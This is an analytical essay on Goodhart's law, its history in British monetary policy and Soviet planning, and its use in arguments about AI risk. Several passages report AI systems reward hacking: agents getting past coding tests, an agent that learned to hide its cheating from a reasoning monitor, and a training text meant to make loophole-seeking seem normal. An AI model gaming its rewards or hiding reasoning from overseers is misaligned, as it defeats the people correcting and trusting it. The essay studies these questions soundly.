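# Goodhart's Law and Stories of Gamed Institutions in Arguments about AI Risk

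## Goodhart's law and the terms the argument uses

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops tracking what people want it to track once they use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England and made the original remark in 1975 about monetary control. Other people have since applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. Writers who warn about advanced AI cite it often, usually with a story, such as one about a Soviet factory that made useless nails, a bounty that led people to breed cobras, or a bank that opened accounts nobody had asked for. They cite it because developers train AI systems to raise a numerical score, and the score is rarely exactly what the developers want.

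In an invented example, a town council wants residents to read more. It can't measure how much people read, so it counts library loans, and then starts paying each branch by the number of loans. Librarians at one branch begin checking out armfuls of books on Friday evening and checking them back in on Monday. Loans triple, but residents read about as much as they did before.

The *true goal* is what the council wants, which is more reading. The loan count is the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a person, an institution or an algorithm pushes the proxy up. When the council only glanced at the loan figures once a year, there was hardly any pressure, and the figures were a decent guide to reading. There was plenty of pressure once salaries depended on the figures.

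Now suppose the council hands the job to a program that decides which books to suggest to which residents. Its developers train it by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever earned a higher score. That score is called the *reward*, and here it is the number of loans. If the program can also renew loans, and a renewal counts as a loan, training may produce a program that renews every borrowed book every night. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Some writers call it *specification gaming*. Unlike the librarians, the program need not know the rules, though both names suggest a cheat who does. It can learn to renew books simply because renewals raised the score during training.

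*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this vocabulary into symbols. The true goal is a function G(s), the real value of a system's state *s* to the "regulator", meaning whoever sets the target. The regulator does not know enough to act on G directly, so it acts on a proxy, M(s). In the simplest version, the regulator accepts only states where M(s) ≥ *c*, and optimises harder by raising the threshold *c*. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between G and M caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse, only one of which requires a second party with goals of its own.

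The definition concerns the relationship between G and M, and does not require G to fall. If the librarians fake two thousand loans but also start a children's story hour to attract a few real ones, the loan count becomes useless for judging how much the town reads, even though the town reads more than it did before. An argument from Goodhart's law to harm therefore needs another step.

### Money in Britain, 1971 to 1975

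Goodhart's original remark came from a more technical setting than the stories people now tell under its name. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. Past data showed a fairly steady relationship between the stock of money and national income in current prices, and hence inflation, so money growth looked like a usable intermediate target. Money could be defined in several ways. The narrow measure, M1, covers roughly cash and current accounts, and the broad measure, M3, adds deposits that earn interest.

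Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold from incomes, prices and interest rates. One of them concluded in 1972 that such equations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a later research paper from the Bank, Hacche gave such equations a harder test by fitting them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and forecasting each of the next ten quarters. Forecasts counted as significantly wrong if they missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, the typical size of its misses. The M1 forecasts were significantly wrong in two of the ten quarters and the M3 forecasts in eight. In all eight, M3 had grown faster than predicted. Over the whole forecast period, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

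Hacche blamed a 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control, in which the authorities scrapped the ceilings on bank lending and the big banks gave up the cartel that had fixed their interest rates. Banks started to bid against one another for large deposits, which M3 includes but M1 does not. Much the same had happened in Canada after a similar reform in 1967. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equations, they explained the M3 figures better, though not fully.

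Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the episode, explains why the old equations were unlikely to keep working. Under the cartel, the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates had never moved, so no equation fitted to those years could capture its effect. After 1971 the gap narrowed and at times went negative. A company could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money at another and keep the difference. This practice, called the "merry-go-round", increased M3 but had very little effect on the real economy. One of the Bank's main tools for restraining credit, a demand that banks place "special deposits" with it, narrowed the gap further and so encouraged the practice.

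This is an odd founding case for a law about gamed targets. The companies on the merry-go-round wanted the interest margin and did not care about M3. Nobody paid them to move a statistic, so they have little in common with the librarians. M3 had official standing, but Britain did not publish a target for it until 1976. In February 1971, Goodhart had argued inside the Bank for watching M1 instead, because the reform would make M3 misleading. The Bank did not act on his advice, and M1 stayed close to expectations. But if Hacche is right about the cause, the reform would have broken the M3 equation whether or not any official was watching M3.

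At the end of 1973, policy put pressure on the money supply figure itself. The prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart came up with the "corset", a penalty on banks that bid for additional interest-bearing deposits. A Bank paper of that November gave the corset's main objective as containing the growth of M3. Goodhart remembers writing the proposal in "a deeply cynical spirit" and is still proud of it.

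Goodhart based the 1975 remark on evidence from other countries as well as Britain. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short retrospective entry, Goodhart recalls that many of the relationships between money and income had broken down by then. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973-74 could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the aggregate that the authorities had chosen as their target. This led Goodhart to say at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities lean on it to control the economy. Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation", with no deeper analysis.

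The comparison is subject to a *selection effect*, a bias that comes from how somebody picked the cases. Each country had tended to choose the aggregate whose relationship with incomes had looked most stable until then. Whatever looks best in past data has usually had some luck, so some disappointment was to be expected anyway. But the loss of that luck does not easily explain why the chosen aggregate ended up worse than the others, so that part of the observation still deserves attention.

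The inference from M3 to another quantity failed for people who wanted to use it to guide policy. The measurement of M3 itself did not get worse, since the Bank could add up deposits as well in 1973 as it could in 1970.

### Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

People often use the same name for Goodhart's law and the closely related *Campbell's law*. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, seems to have reached his version first, with formulations going back to 1969. His law predicts that as decisions come to depend on a social indicator, people will try harder to corrupt it. The indicator will also, in the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor.

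Goodhart's sentence does not include that second prediction. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) illustrates the difference with a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that the number of questions each student asks will count toward the grade. The students then ask questions that get in the way of learning, so the count stops being informative and the lesson gets worse. Most of the famous stories of gamed institutions, including the one about the library, are Campbell stories in this sense, whatever name their tellers use.

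The *Lucas critique*, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is about predicting the effects of a policy change. Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under the old policy. A new policy gives people reason to behave differently, so the old relationships are a poor guide to its effects. A change of rules is enough to cause this, even if nobody sets a target. The events of 1971 fit the Lucas critique better than they fit Campbell's law, and arguably better than they fit Goodhart's law.

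Goodhart thinks the law captures the core of the Lucas critique and is "rather more general", because a target may change the behaviour of the authorities as well as that of the people they regulate. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they hit it, so they may act differently themselves or ignore it when they see someone manipulating the figures. In the town with the library, for example, the council might suspect that the loan figures are manipulated on Friday evenings and print them in its annual report anyway.

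### How "tend to" disappeared

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern (1997), an article on the spread of audit in British universities. Her example is the upper second-class degree, or "2.1", which distinguishes less between students the more people expect it as the normal result. Strathern credits Keith Hoskin with calling this Goodhart's law, and cites a chapter on the history of accountability that he had published the year before. Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and that this was coming to be recognised as "one of the overriding laws of our times". Hoskin had therefore already generalised the law when Strathern gave it its more memorable wording.

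The evidence that Goodhart himself dropped the hedge "tend to" earlier is doubtful. A biographical page, *Charles Goodhart*, attributes a version in which the regularity simply "will collapse" to his 1984 book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. But that book reprints the original paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), and Goodhart recommends the 1984 text as the best source for the sentence with "tend to". Takeda and Ueda, two economists writing about Japanese money data, also quote the hedged wording, from page 116 of the 1975 paper.

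Goodhart's original remark in Sydney was about a regularity, which is a relationship between two quantities, while Hoskin's and Strathern's later versions are about a measure. Goodhart said that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, but in Hoskin's version becoming a target is enough to make any measure bad. The scope also widened, from some equations for money to any numerical measure. Goodhart does not seem to mind these changes, and says that Strathern "restated the same concept". Manheim and Garrabrant, however, suspect that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning is no longer clear.

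Goodhart is too generous here, because the two sentences need different evidence. "Tend to" is a claim about frequency. Supporting it requires comparing relationships that people put under pressure with similar ones that people left alone, and showing that the pressured ones break down more often. How often something happens among all comparable cases is its *base rate*, and without one, even many breakdowns are weak evidence of a tendency. Hacche's figures for M3 and M1 are a small example of the evidence needed, with forecasts, error sizes and a comparison case, but they cannot separate the effect of official pressure from the effect of the reform. A single vivid failure can serve only as an *existence proof*, a true case showing that the thing can happen.

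Read literally, Strathern's sentence has no exceptions. Examples of failed measures can't prove it, however many there are, and a single measure that stayed good while people aimed at it would refute it. Manheim writes about how metrics fail, but still credits the trend towards measurement with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education. These improvements show that targets can serve true goals. They don't refute Strathern's sentence, because the measures themselves may still have got worse, as in the story hour example, but they are awkward for anyone who takes the slogan as a reason to expect every target to backfire.

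A claim without exceptions needs an argument from the structure of the problem, and such an argument exists for one modest version of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy equals the true goal plus random error. Picking the cases with the highest proxy values then also picks cases where the error was large and positive, so their true value will on average be lower than the proxy indicates. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, this applies to every inexact measure, and the proof doesn't depend on historical examples. But the result is much weaker than the slogan, because the shortfall may be small and, in this simple model, the chosen cases are still better on average than cases picked without the proxy. The arithmetic doesn't establish the alarming version, in which hard pressure makes the proxy and the true goal diverge badly. That version needs either a count of cases or a more specific account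 of how the two diverge.

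## The argument from gamed targets to dangerous AI

An argument that begins with Goodhart's law and ends in catastrophe needs several claims that are not part of the law. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can only give an AI system a proxy for what they want.
2. Optimisation pressure on a proxy separates it from the true goal.
3. A stronger optimiser separates them further.
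4. If the optimiser is capable enough, the loss is catastrophic.
5. Nobody corrects the problem in time.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend something close to all five premises, without using stories about factories or cobras, and conclude that developers need a limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Most writers state two or three of the premises and tell a story, usually about premise 2, that pressure pulls a proxy away from the true goal.

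### From nail factories to reward functions

In March 2010 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, posted a short essay on why Goodhart's law matters. Its main example was the Soviet nail factory. Factories made lots of tiny, useless nails when planners set targets by number, and a few giant ones when planners set them by weight. The forum's wiki entry, *Goodhart's law*, still lists the essay along with more than a hundred other posts.

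The essay then described how a target fails. G is the true goal, which superiors have not managed to define, and G* is the proxy they set instead. A few well-meaning subordinates may work out what G is and suggest a better target, but most people pursue G*. Those who pursue only G* get ahead of those who try to pursue both, and over time a high score on G* becomes a less and less reliable sign of G.

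This last step is a better guide to AI than the nail example. Competition favours whoever scores highest on G*, whether or not anybody sets out to cheat, and the training of an AI system also favours whatever scores highest. The essay did not make that comparison and mentioned AI only as a possible remedy. One remedy it listed was *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. With a complete definition of G, nobody would need G*. The essay's author liked this remedy best but suspected that the preference was mostly personal. A commenter objected that until somebody designs and defines it properly, coherent extrapolated volition is a black box that everyone agrees to call good. This objection applies premise 1 to the remedy itself. Other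 commenters disputed how badly the Soviet economy had performed and whether G and G* have to diverge.

Six years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a case in which the AI system itself games the target. The designer of a cleaning robot notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, so he or she rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot pours it down the drain. The paper lists Goodhart's law as only one of six sources of reward hacking. Another is that a robot can judge its work only by what it perceives, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

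Amodei and colleagues told no stories about human institutions, and they set aside the extreme scenarios about superintelligence that were prominent in public discussion. They thought these failures might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct them without too much harm. They expected more trouble from complicated rewards and from agents that act over long periods. They also anticipated the objection that a bad reward is just one designer's mistake, and answered that such mistakes have general causes that researchers can study, such as goals that a system can only partly observe.

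Other writers put more weight on premise 3, that stronger optimisers make things worse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, presents Yudkowsky's combination of Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*. In decision analysis, the optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest estimate to be an overestimate. The most uncertain estimates cause the most harm. In the entry's example, five options are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others are worth minus $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate gets one of the bad options about nine times in ten.

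A more powerful AI would search through more options and so have more chances to find errors in the definition of its goal. The entry also includes the examples of accountants who adjust balance sheets to meet a capital requirement, and of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. But the case for premise 3 depends on the arithmetic and would be just as strong without the examples. According to the entry, though, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

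In 2022 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law: if people optimise a measure effectively, the thing it is supposed to measure will get worse. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition does not include this decline in the true goal. Sohl-Dickstein based the strong version on *overfitting*. At first, a model in training improves on both its sample of data and new data. Later it may keep improving on the sample while getting worse on new data.

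Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the same thing happens in schools, science and politics, and gave a list of examples that he called "possibly facile". The list starts with schools that teach to the test and ends with a company whose AI-run factory turns the whole solar system into paperclips. Both examples have the same three-line format of goal, proxy and result, so a reader can go from a familiar complaint about schools to the end of the world without seeing the premises needed to connect them.

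Overfitting is also an awkward basis for premise 3. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with four adjustable numbers gave a smooth curve, the one with ten swung wildly between the points, and the one with 10,000 was smooth again. He therefore listed greater capability as a possible remedy, though he thought it a terrible idea for institutions that pursue the wrong goals. The toy experiment is about too little data rather than a wrong target, so it doesn't show whether a very capable system would be safe with a bad proxy.

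As of July 2026, the Soviet factory story in the LessWrong wiki entry is about tiny shoes instead of tiny nails. The entry moves directly from this story to a powerful AI that optimises a proxy for what humans care about.

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI argued that making AI models more intelligent is unlikely to solve the problem of reward hacking, since even humans hack rewards. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues made the argument in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of reward hacking by models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Citing an article by the historian Michael Vann, they recall in their introduction that the government of Hanoi paid citizens for rat tails in 1902, and that people began to farm rats for the tails, which left the city with more rats than before. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning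 models* (2025), OpenAI's post about the same research, reaches the same conclusion with different examples, including people who share subscription accounts and people who lie about their birthday to get free cake at a restaurant.

By 2026 the link between institutions and AI had become standard background. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses Strathern's sentence to explain why a model learns to look good to its graders without doing what its developers want. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) examines models that exploit gaps in real-world regulations, without being told to, because doing so raises their reward. Earlier arguments used human institutions as a comparison for AI systems, but in this paper the AI systems game the institutions themselves.

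An unusual recent use of these stories is in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies what models pick up from machine-written documents. One text in it, apparently written as training material, opens with Goodhart's Law and the example of British hospitals that met a four-hour waiting target by holding patients in ambulances. It then credits a breakthrough to a Berkeley researcher who seems to be invented. The text complains that when an AI system looks for loopholes in the same way, people treat it as a failure. It uses the stock story to make reward hacking look normal to an AI model.

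### What the stories leave bare

A story about a bad target does not show that no good target was available. In a comment on the 2010 essay, a former employee of an internet provider described how support staff, who were judged on the number of cases they closed, closed email cases without investigating them. The employee persuaded the company to adopt a better measure, the total time customers had been waiting, across the whole team. If a customer wrote back, the case also returned to its old place in the queue, so staff could no longer close it for good.

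Premise 1 therefore needs an argument of its own. Maier and colleagues point out that training requires an explicit mathematical function, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and are often inconsistent. They add that even a perfect function would not be enough, because developers have limited data, computing time and model size, so the resulting system only approximates the objective they wrote down. The nail story lacks this second gap, since the factory did exactly what its target required. Both points make it very plausible that some gap will remain, though they give little indication of its size.

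The stories are relevant to premise 2 because they are about a measure diverging from its goal under pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in training. Early on, high reward goes with real quality. Reward hacking begins when further training shifts the model towards outputs that earn more reward but are lower in quality. The survey adds that this rarely looks like total collapse.

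To support premise 3, we would have to compare weak and strong optimisers of the same proxy. The Hanoi story includes no comparison of clever rat farmers with stupid ones. Baker and colleagues offer at least the beginnings of one for AI systems. They found that as they scaled up training, their agents discovered hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it is the right kind of evidence.

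Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that stronger optimisation widens the gap but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre, cut off from the rest of the economy, would have only benchmarks to aim at, so it would get better at benchmarks and merely appear to approach superintelligence. As an example, Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one coding benchmark. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to need long and expensive practice in the real world.

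The two arguments differ on what goes wrong when pursuing the proxy no longer serves the true goal. In the argument for catastrophe, the system becomes very capable and pursues the wrong thing, while in Reed's it becomes less capable than its scores suggest. Goodhart's law is compatible with both, but the nail factory looks more like Reed's case, because its output was less useful than its figures suggested and it posed no danger to the planners.

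The stories give even less support to premise 4. Even if they are true, the results were bad nails in the Soviet Union and more rats in Hanoi, not catastrophe. To argue for catastrophe, Maier and colleagues also rely on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to keep running, gain resources and resist correction. They use Goodhart's law to explain why the system's goal is wrong, and instrumental convergence to explain why a wrong goal is dangerous. Their conclusion is conditional on instrumental convergence. They also call a severe breakdown between proxy and goal only a "plausible default", partly because the mathematical results behind it cover only particular families of probability distributions.

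In every story about a gamed target, somebody noticed the gaming. Taken at face value, this counts against premise 5, but it reflects a selection effect. Nobody can tell a story about a failure that nobody noticed, so we can't use the stories to estimate how many such failures there are.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests one reason correction might fail. In what the paper calls the "Goodhart regime", an agent moves effort from the parts of its work that the evaluator doesn't check to the parts that the evaluator does, and developers can reduce the problem by checking more. In the "Campbell regime", a more capable agent also produces work that is harder to assess, so the checking gets worse. The paper offers this as a conjecture.

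Baker and colleagues saw correction succeed in one case and fail, on a small scale, in another. When their agent found two tricks for getting past the tests on its coding tasks, staff noticed the tricks and fixed the bugs that allowed them. In a separate experiment, they penalised an agent whenever its written reasoning revealed cheating. With enough training, the agent learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

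### Four parts a story can play

Whether a story has to be true depends on what its teller uses it for. An *illustration* only has to make an idea clear. The bleach-pouring robot is one, and nobody would object that it never existed. Synthesis AI, in a blog post about AI safety, tells the cobra story as the classic example of a bad incentive. It then says that the story seems to be an exaggeration and that it is strange how widely people still cite it, but the story illustrates the idea just as clearly after this admission.

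Baker and colleagues use the Hanoi rats as an existence proof, which needs only one case, though that case has to be true. The inference is better than it may look. Someone who thinks that enough intelligence prevents reward hacking has to explain the rat farmers, who did not share the government's goal of having fewer rats, though they presumably understood it very well. If historians found that the farms never existed, the example of the free birthday cake would support the argument nearly as well. Neither example supports the further claim that greater capability makes hacking worse, for which Baker and colleagues cite other research and their own experience.

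A *mechanism* is the causal process by which a proxy and a true goal diverge. To learn about AI from the mechanism in a human story, one needs reason to think that a similar process operates in AI. The rat farmers wanted money, knew what the officials wanted and saw a way to get paid without providing it. A model in training need not resemble them in any of these respects. In both cases, though, the reward is attached to something that is easier to produce than the true goal, and the process favours whatever produces it. The competition step in the 2010 essay has this form. The cunning in these stories is the part least likely to carry over to AI, at least to systems that do not plan.

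People can also count stories of gamed targets to estimate how often targets are gamed. This requires a fair sample, meaning a list of targets chosen without regard to how they turned out. Amodei and colleagues came close to making such an estimate when they wrote that reward hacking had appeared in so many domains that it may be "a deep and general problem". The variety of domains is decent evidence that the causes are general, but it doesn't show how often reward hacking happens, because they did not count the rewards that had worked as intended.

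Problems arise when a writer changes the role of a story partway through an argument. A writer may present the cobra story as proof that incentives backfire and then, when someone questions the history, say it was only an illustration. That is fair if the argument didn't depend on the story as proof, but otherwise the writer needs to provide another case.

### Barnett's objection to analogies

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objected to most of the analogies people use to discuss AI risk. He complained that audiences constantly mistake them for arguments, and that speakers often intend them that way. His ten examples included a superior alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice and an engineered virus. None was a story about a gamed target, though one speaker had compared AI to corporations.

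Barnett thought an analogy could explain a new concept, put a picture in someone's head, or serve as an example from a class of comparable cases, to establish a base rate or form the basis of a model. He thought the first two uses could be helpful but made bad arguments. He considered the third weak until somebody made it rigorous by looking for all the relevant examples, including those that don't evoke the preferred image.

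Barnett's main example came from a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not picked a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment to be logically possible, but he saw no reason to prefer either animal as a guide to how plausible it is. He suspected that people choose the chimpanzee because it is frightening. He said people similarly compare AI training to human evolution when they could compare it to what a person learns in a lifetime. He also accused them of a double standard, because they are quick to find flaws in comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps.

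Barnett's question applies to the nail factory with little change. Why use that factory as the example, rather than one that met its target with usable nails? But stories about institutions have an advantage over the chimpanzee example. They are supposed to describe real events, and targets can be listed, so it is at least possible to imagine the search for all relevant cases that Barnett asks for.

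One commenter replied that most people need something concrete to think with, so giving up analogies would be a losing strategy. This is probably true of readers, but it only defends using analogies as illustrations. Barnett's complaint was that people treat illustrations as evidence, and the persuasiveness of analogies makes that worse. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read about a virus put more emphasis on policies modelled on public health, even though the metaphor gave them no new information about crime. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

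Another commenter applied the same criticism to Barnett's own expectations. Barnett had described a future in which people deliberately shape AI systems to fill human roles in society, and had called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The commenter replied that "straightforward" was also a metaphor, with no explicit model behind it, and that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The objection to Barnett's picture seems fair, though he had said that it was deliberately evocative and not an argument, but it doesn't support the chimpanzee analogy.

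The same commenter's more damaging point about base rates was that people can always dispute which class a case belongs to. Someone counting failed targets has to decide whether a language model in training belongs with factories, with students before an exam or only with other computer programs, and the result may depend on that choice. In a separate reply, another reader suggested that the difference between an analogy and a class of comparable cases is a matter of degree. On this view, a comparison is worth more when it is harder for an opponent to produce an equally good rival class.

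The commenter who had defended analogies as a means of persuasion also suggested pairing each one with a plausible rival and explaining which fits better. The commenter thought the podcast had done this by comparing the chimpanzee analogy with the Google Maps one. Barnett answered that few informed optimists think of AI as like Google Maps, so the rival was weak. The method seems to work only if the other side chooses the rival.

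LawAI takes a milder view than Barnett, holding that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for illustrations but too lenient for stories offered as evidence, because whether people in Hanoi farmed rats for the bounty is a matter of fact. The fair comparison for a story of a gamed institution is an ordinary target that worked as intended, perhaps something like the internet provider's measure of waiting time. Such cases are hard to find in writing about Goodhart's law, because there isn't much to tell about a factory that meets its quota with usable nails.

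## Soviet production targets

In the usual version of the nail story, a factory with a quota for the number of nails makes hundreds of thousands of tiny ones. When planners in Moscow switch the quota to weight, it makes a few nails the size of railway spikes. Some people tell the story as a warning about careless measurement, and others as a joke about central planning.

The story is so persuasive because only the unit of the target changes, yet the output goes wrong in the opposite direction. The factory keeps the same managers, workers and machines. If that really happened, it would be close to an experiment. It would be hard to blame the tiny nails on laziness or poor equipment once the same people had started making giant ones.

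### The nail in *Krokodil*

The giant nail appeared in a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official answers that it doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its nail plan in one go. One LessWrong commenter dated the cartoon to about 1960, but others trace it to the magazine's fifth issue of 1954. Descriptions of the drawing also vary. The economist Paul Craig Roberts remembered two cranes holding up the nail while the manager received the Order of Lenin. Myles Kelleher's book *Social Problems in a Free Society* describes one crane and doesn't mention a medal.

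*Newsweek* reported the story as fact in 1957, placing the factory in "Kubishev" on the Volga, presumably the city of Kuibyshev. In this version, the manager exceeded his quota by making only small nails. When builders complained that they could not get large ones, the planners switched the quota to weight, and he made only large ones. He never made medium nails because they did not help him meet either quota. This is more believable than the usual version, since builders can use both small and large nails. But if the cartoon is from 1954, it predates the report, and *Newsweek* may have printed a joke as news. The cartoonist may also have exaggerated something true. Nobody seems to have identified the factory beyond its city.

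People also change the story as they pass it on. The wiki replaced nails with shoes, and one LessWrong commenter added a third part in which the planners set the target by value and get the world's first solid-gold nail factory. Kelleher describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of small but wearable boys' shoes because it could get more pairs out of its allotted leather that way.

The nail story can serve as an illustration even if it isn't true. It is too weak to prove that such gaming happened, because it depends on one magazine report that does not name the factory, and a writer who needs a true case can find better ones.

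### Chandeliers, armchairs and sheet steel

Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet Union, described several cases in which production targets distorted output. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) he called it "notorious" that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick, and said that planning in tons had also made sheet glass too heavy and paper too thick. His *Economic History of the USSR* (1969) explains that a steel mill risked missing its plan if it accepted orders for thin sheet. This was presumably because a ton of thin sheet takes more rolling than a ton of thick. Transport depots had plans in ton-kilometres (the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels), and sent lorries on useless journeys to fulfil them.

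Nove also cited a complaint by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in a speech to the party's Central Committee on 29 June 1959. *Pravda* and Zaria Vostoka (1959), a party newspaper in Soviet Georgia, printed the speech on 2 July. Khrushchev said that a chandelier factory earned more the heavier its chandeliers were, because planners valued its output by the ton. Factories therefore made enormous chandeliers and used up copper. They fulfilled the plan, but Khrushchev asked who needed this plan, which is nearly the same question the worker in the cartoon asks about the nail.

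Furniture factories had plans in roubles, so they had reason to make one massive, expensive armchair instead of many plain chairs. Planners measured many kinds of machinery by weight, and Khrushchev said this made machine frames twice as heavy as necessary. Zaria Vostoka's version of the speech mentions armchairs, but Nove's summary mentions over-large sofas. Unless Nove used a newspaper that reported the speech differently, even this careful historian changed the product slightly.

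Khrushchev added that everybody understood the problem with the furniture and talked about it a great deal, but the armchairs still won. This is relevant to the last premise of the argument about AI, that nobody corrects the problem in time, because people noticed the gaming long before they managed to stop it.

Another passage in Khrushchev's speech is better evidence than the chandelier story, because he named the factory, the director and the sum, which can be checked. A factory in Saratov was still making an old gear-cutting machine, although engineers had designed automated models in 1955 that were 50% more productive. The old production line ran smoothly, and changing models would have meant setting it up again. The regional economic council paid the factory's staff several hundred thousand roubles in bonuses for exceeding the plan, including 21,000 for the director, Zakharov. Khrushchev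 had a political reason to attack such people, since he was campaigning for new technology. He named no chandelier factory, and the newspaper records laughter in the hall when he mentioned the chandeliers, so they may already have been a familiar joke.

Nove introduced his list by saying that a large number of "semi-anecdotal examples can readily be assembled". He was conceding that he had no survey of factories, only cases that somebody had found striking enough to report, and that anyone who looks for such cases will find them. In a country with tens of thousands of factories and farms, examples from one in a thousand would fill a chapter. But the "semi" is fair, because Nove could give a date and a newspaper for the chandeliers, which is more than most people who tell the nail story can do.

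The examples are more useful as evidence of a mechanism. In each, the factory could more easily raise the figure that planners counted by adding weight or ornament than by making what customers wanted. The mechanism also depended on customers having little power to refuse, because goods were scarce and customers often had no other supplier. A Western steel mill that made only thick sheet would have lost its customers to another mill, whatever its internal targets.

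### How managers met the plan

The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet émigrés for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), a study of factory managers in the 1930s and 1940s. The managers hoarded labour and materials, rushed to finish their quotas at the end of each plan period, and favoured products that were easy to make over those that customers needed. A director who missed the monthly plan by a single percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, according to Berliner, as cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), an archival study of Soviet accounting fraud. By Harrison's wage figures, the 21,000 roubles that Zakharov received in Saratov equalled nearly two years' pay for an average state employee.

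Berliner's interviewees said that managers rarely dared to invent a figure outright but often "prolonged the day", counting output from the start of the next month towards the current one. Later interviewers heard much the same. Nearly all the people they spoke to knew of false reports and described them as small. Harrison points out that this testimony is limited because the Soviet authorities let only fairly junior people emigrate, and many of them knew of the events only at second hand.

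Harrison used the records of courts and party investigators to study the offence of *pripiski*, or "add-ons", in which managers included fictional goods in their reports. A crackdown after a secret decree of July 1946 led to 160 trials in nine months, and Harrison had summaries of 59 of them. He also had records of 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that the party's control commission investigated and considered proven. Where the records give a figure, the average shortfall that managers had covered up was 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. Harrison has put the coded cases online in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so other researchers can check them.

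Some of the cases are as odd as the nail story. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had completed its monthly plan, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. It was also late with the September plan, but reported 100.3% and won third prize in a national competition. Workers grumbled that the factory had not earned the prize, which probably gave the fraud away. In 1958 local officials in Kalinin province who were short of dairy products had farms buy butter from shops in Moscow and Leningrad and sell it to the state again. At the end of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster and running water, and some had no roof.

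Most of these cases involve false reports, whereas the factory in the nail story truthfully reports its output of useless nails. The tank factory, for example, reported tanks that did not yet exist. The transport cases include both kinds of gaming. One depot in Harrison's files made up journeys for its drivers, while Nove's lorries really drove their pointless kilometres. An honest auditor could have caught the depot by checking whether the journeys took place, but Nove's lorries would have passed that check. The unfinished flats fall in between, since the buildings were there to see but the report misdescribed them.

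Harrison also found that managers seldom claimed much more than the plan required. In the 16 party cases that give a figure, the lowest false report was exactly 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Managers had good reason to stop there, because planners would respond to a high figure by raising the next quota. Developers usually train an AI system to get as much reward as it can, with no comparable penalty for a high score. Soviet factories are therefore a poor guide to what happens when an optimiser maximises a proxy.

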